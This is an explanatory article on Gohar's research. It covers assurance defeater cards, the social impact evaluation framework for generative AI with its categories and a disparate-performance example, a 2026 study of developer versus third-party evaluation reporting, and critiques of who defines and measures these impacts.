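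The drone example is a system for avoiding other aircraft when the pilot can't see the drone. It combines radar, cameras and the position signals that aircraft broadcast. The safety argument relied on the assumption that several sensors would make detection more reliable. But when the sensors are badly calibrated, combining them can make errors worse, and the system may alternate between avoiding an object and ignoring it. According to the card, keeping the camera from pointing too close to the Sun is a partial fix, but some drones can't use it and the system may still miss aircraft.

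According to the card, delays of more than 1.5 seconds broke a two-second limit, but it includes no explanation of how. A reviewer could spot this gap and ask about it, which would be harder if the team had written only "the sensors may fail". Gohar and colleagues complain that many published defeaters are no more specific than "Unless it doesn't work."

The second example is a circuit made of DNA, a technology that could one day help deliver drugs inside the body. The team released 12 more cards covering seven systems. They recommend starting with projects where one team builds the system and another maintains it, since the maintainers are most likely not to know the original reasoning.

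The paper warns about "defeater hacking", in which a team records easy problems and leaves out serious ones to make a system look safe. It compares this to superficial evaluation in machine learning, citing a study of bias mitigation methods that Gohar wrote with Prakhar Ganesh. The cards can't prevent this on their own, but outside assessments and automatic searches of failure records might help. The researchers have not yet tested whether the cards help auditors find more problems, or whether busy engineers would fill them in.

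## What has Gohar contributed to evaluating the social impact of generative AI?

Gohar has worked on social impact evaluation mostly in large teams. The part of this work closest to Gohar's own fairness research concerns models that perform better for some groups of people than for others.

### The framework

AI developers routinely publish scores for how well a model reasons or writes code, but there is no comparable standard for measuring its effects on people. Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023) proposed the beginnings of one in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*. They invited 30 experts from industry, universities, civil society and government to two workshops, the first to discuss what impacts different kinds of generative AI could have, and the second to look at existing ways of measuring those impacts and what the measurements miss. Participants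 could choose to become authors.

The framework has two halves. The first covers the base system, which is a generative model and its components, such as training data, considered before anyone has chosen a particular use. This half has seven categories:

| Category | What evaluators look for | A main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, stereotypes and representational harms | Harmful associations with social groups | The meaning of group labels varies by place and time |
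| Cultural values and sensitive content | Hate speech, violence, culturally offensive output | Studies often treat a country as a single culture |
| Disparate performance | Worse results for some groups | Small groups provide little data |
| Environmental costs | Energy use and carbon emissions | Hardware makers and data centres disclose too little |
| Privacy and data protection | Personal data that the model memorised and can reveal | Training data is too large to inspect fully |
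| Financial costs | Spending on data, computing and labour | Estimates often count only computing |
| Data and content moderation labour | Pay, conditions and psychological support | Developers document little of this work |

The second half covers effects that depend on how people use a system. Its five categories are:

- trustworthiness and autonomy, such as people relying on false answers
- inequality, marginalisation and violence, such as sexual images of people who never consented
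- concentration of authority, including surveillance and military use
- labour and creativity, such as job losses and disputes over copyright
- ecosystem and environment, including the gap between those who can afford to build AI and those who cannot.

These effects are harder to test. For example, the framework suggests studying trust by repeatedly surveying people in several countries. The first version left out existential risk and other effects on future generations. It covered only harms that people had already documented or that followed directly from current methods.

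The later version names the contributors to each section. Gohar is one of 14 people credited on bias, one of nine on disparate performance and one of five on environmental costs. Gohar is not credited on any of the 12 societal sections, including the one on the environment, which credits the other four contributors to the environmental costs section. The lists do not show who wrote which passages.

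### Disparate performance as an example

Disparate performance means that a model works less well for some groups than for others, as when a voice generator cannot produce a Scottish accent. The framework separates this from representational bias, which concerns how a model portrays people. A story generator that makes every nurse a woman has this bias.

Suppose a team tests a chatbot on 900 questions in English and 100 in Swahili. It answers 90% of the English questions correctly and 50% of the Swahili ones. Its overall score is (810 + 50) / 1,000 = 86%, which obscures its poor performance in Swahili. The framework recommends publishing results for each group separately. The team could also report the worst group's score, 50%, or the ratio of the lowest score to the highest, 50/90 = 0.56, where 1 would mean equal performance.

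A gap like this can arise because there is less Swahili text online, or because developers have filtered out some of what exists. Safety measures can also widen the gap. A filter for offensive language may delete harmless writing by people who have reclaimed a slur, which leaves the model worse at handling the way they speak. The framework therefore recommends measuring disparate performance again after adding safety measures. A drop in performance could be an early sign of "community erasure", one of the framework's societal harms.

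The measurement problems also appear in Gohar's survey of intersectional fairness. With 100 questions, the margin of error on the Swahili score is about 10 percentage points. Splitting those questions equally among ten dialects would raise the margin for each to about 30 points. The framework cites the survey (reference 133) for the problem of too many subgroups and for a list of possible measures. Its bibliography also includes Gohar's ensemble study and drone airspace survey.

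Some of the measures on that list suit older kinds of AI better than generative AI. One is the effort a rejected person would need to make to get a better decision. That is a sensible measure for loan applications, but it is unclear how to apply it to a chatbot's answer or a generated picture.

The environmental section is further from Gohar's earlier research. It describes tools that estimate a model's emissions and explains why their results are hard to compare. For instance, there is no agreement on what an AI system's total carbon footprint should include.

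### How Gohar joined

The first version of the framework had 18 authors, not including Gohar. The team announced another session at the 2023 FAccT conference to help revise the paper, and Gohar planned to volunteer there. Gohar is one of 14 new authors on the later version, which has 31 in total.

The session is the most likely way Gohar joined, but this is an inference, since no source confirms that they attended it. They could also have joined through their fairness research, which the framework cites.

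### Workshops, talks and benchmarks

The 2024 EvalEval workshop, which Gohar co-organised, shifted the focus from what to evaluate to how to evaluate it well. The announced speakers included Abigail Jacobs, who studies measurement in machine learning at the University of Michigan; Su Lin Blodgett, who studies harms from language technology at Microsoft; and Lee Wan Sie, who leads AI governance work at a Singapore government agency.

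That year Gohar spoke at Princeton, Stanford and London Data Week. The London talk, "How Good are AI-Language Models in Global Languages?", was on a topic close to the Swahili example above. Gohar's CV gives only the titles of these talks, not their content.

Gohar and Talat (2025) give more detail in a summary of the framework for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. They complain that developers document too little and that the people most affected by AI have too little say in evaluating it. They also raise questions that the framework leaves open, such as how separate the evaluations for different parts of AI safety should be, how to handle conflicting values, and what to prioritise. The lack of guidance on priorities is a gap, because the framework recommends giving every category equal importance, which does not help a developer who can run only a few tests. Because the summary is a joint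 account of a group's paper, it does not show which of these concerns are Gohar's own.

Gohar is also one of many authors on two safety benchmarks from MLCommons. Version 0.5, an early release from 2024, is now mainly of historical interest. AILuminate v1.0 followed in 2025, with about 100 authors. Gohar took part in both, but such long author lists give little indication of what they did.

### What developers and outsiders report

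The framework describes what evaluators could measure. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, by Reuel and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), examines what evaluators report in practice. It compares evaluations by a model's own developer (first-party) with those by outsiders (third-party). It uses the framework's seven base-system categories rather than AILuminate's, which the researchers considered too detailed for the purpose.

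Gohar's credits on this paper are for methodology, investigation, drafting and editing. That is a broader role than their three sections of the framework.

The team collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 248 later sources. Of the later sources, 211 were entirely third-party, 17 were entirely first-party and 20 were a mixture. Volunteers scored each report from 0 to 3 on how much detail it gave. For privacy, the scale would work like this:

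- 0: The report contains no privacy evaluation.
- 1: It makes a vague statement, such as "We check for privacy leaks."
- 2: It gives a result, such as the share of tests in which the model revealed personal data, but not enough about the method.
- 3: It explains the test well enough for readers to understand the result properly.

For environmental and financial costs, a developer could earn one point for technical details that would let readers estimate them, such as the type of chip and the running time. Two people independently scored 390 items. They agreed exactly on 85% and were within one point on 96%, so the scores depend little on who gave them.

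Coverage varied widely between categories:

| Category | Release reports that mentioned it | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and representational harms | 33% | 465 |
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Disparate performance | 35% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 41% | 154 |
| Privacy | 17% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 46% | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 8% | 0 |

The third-party column counts each model separately, so a study that tested ten models counts ten times. Outsiders can test what a model produces, so they have many results on sensitive content. They cannot easily find out how many people labelled the training data, where those people live or what they earned, so they can evaluate this only if the developer publishes the information.

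First-party evaluations scored 0.77 on average and third-party ones 2.64. Part of this gap exists because a developer's release report got a zero for every category it left out, while third-party evaluations apparently got scores only for the categories they covered. Based on the study's totals, the first-party average is about 1.7 when only the categories each report mentioned are counted, which is still well below the third-party average.

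Environmental reporting has become much less detailed. The average score for new models fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the same quarter of 2025, though the first figure covers only four models. The team also found a decline in reporting on bias. Meta, for example, described bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. This decline was less steady, and the average score for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09 between the last two quarters studied. The searches ended in October 2025, so the study doesn't cover later reporting.

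To find out why reporting was thin, the team interviewed ten people who build or evaluate models, including five at companies. One company employee said of bias, "it's something we downplay", and mentioned the political climate. Another said firms avoid reporting on the environment because they don't want to look bad. A third pointed to a lack of good tests. The interviewers recruited people through their own contacts and showed them charts of the trends before asking about the trends, so the answers are useful as possible explanations but not as independent evidence that the trends exist.

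The paper discloses a conflict of interest. Some members of the EvalEval coalition, including co-authors, had worked on models or evaluations that the study scored. The team says it treated every source the same way. Hugging Face, where one of the lead authors works, scored 0.43, below the industry average of 0.56, so there is no obvious favouritism. A subtler concern is that developers were scored on how well they covered topics that some coalition members had chosen when writing the framework.

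The team also left out joint reports with bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, because these reports cover subjects outside the study's seven categories, such as biosecurity. The framework places tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon in its societal half, under concentration of authority, but the study covered only the base-system half. A developer could therefore test thoroughly for catastrophic risks and still get a low score. The scores measure openness about seven topics, so they are not general safety ratings.

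Reuel and colleagues recommend standard reporting templates, legal protection for developers who disclose problems in good faith, and better access for outside researchers.

### Who has the expertise to judge social impact?

In *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)*, Kahn and Kohli (2024) point out that the nearly 60 experts who developed the framework were all chosen for their professional knowledge. Kahn and Kohli argue that evaluation needs "experiential experts", people who know an impact from their own lives, as well as these "domain experts".

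Their main example comes from Togo, where the government used machine learning and mobile phone records to decide who would receive cash during the Covid-19 pandemic. Privacy specialists worried about surveillance, consent and whether someone could identify people from the data. Villagers worried instead about what would happen if their spouse, household or neighbours saw the records. A privacy evaluation designed only by specialists could miss this. Kahn and Kohli suggest that the framework may lack whole categories, such as the effect of AI on relationships within a community.

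Including such people means helping them understand what they are being asked. Kahn and Kohli first asked villagers to imagine good and bad uses of phone data, and many had no idea what to say. The interviews went better when the researchers explained the data with pictures and stories, then asked how people would feel if particular people saw it. Kahn and Kohli also leave open how many experts of each kind are enough and who should decide when the experts disagree.

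The framework's contributors accept much of this. The paper recommends working with marginalised groups to define privacy, and Gohar and Talat list the lack of participation as a common fault of evaluations. But these statements mostly concern how to carry out evaluations, while Kahn and Kohli also question who chose the categories. Some of the professionals may belong to affected communities, but that is not the same as consulting those communities. The 2026 study used the same seven categories. It acknowledges that the list is incomplete, and its results would leave out any impact that is not on the list.

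### Do the tests measure what they claim to?

Even with the right categories, a test can measure the wrong thing. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI researchers should borrow methods from social scientists, who have long measured disputed ideas such as democracy. They separate four stages, which for text that demeans people would be:

1. The broad idea, which includes every possible meaning of "demeaning".
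2. An explicit definition, such as text that compares certain groups to animals or diseases.
3. A way of measuring it, such as instructions for people who count those comparisons.
4. The resulting counts.

A test can fail because the definition is poor or because the measurement does not match the definition. Software for detecting toxic language fails in the second way. According to the framework, these tools tend to flag mentions of identity groups as toxic and to miss coded insults. A model that writes respectfully about gay people could therefore get a worse score than one that never mentions them.

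Separating the stages could also help with Kahn and Kohli's problem, because villagers in Togo could help decide what counts as a privacy harm without knowing how to program a test for it.

This criticism comes partly from Gohar's collaborators. Blodgett co-wrote both the framework and the paper by Wallach and colleagues. Jacobs, the other measurement specialist at the workshop, also co-wrote the Wallach paper, as did Angelina Wang, who co-wrote the 2026 study. Gohar and his co-authors on the framework agree that evaluations themselves need evaluating.

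Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that they scored only how fully people reported their tests, so a badly designed test could get a 3 if its report was detailed enough. They argue that disclosure is a sensible place to start because nobody can judge a test without knowing how it worked. But their abstract also describes third-party coverage as "more rigorous", when the scores show only that outsiders explain their tests more fully than developers do, not that outsiders' tests are better.
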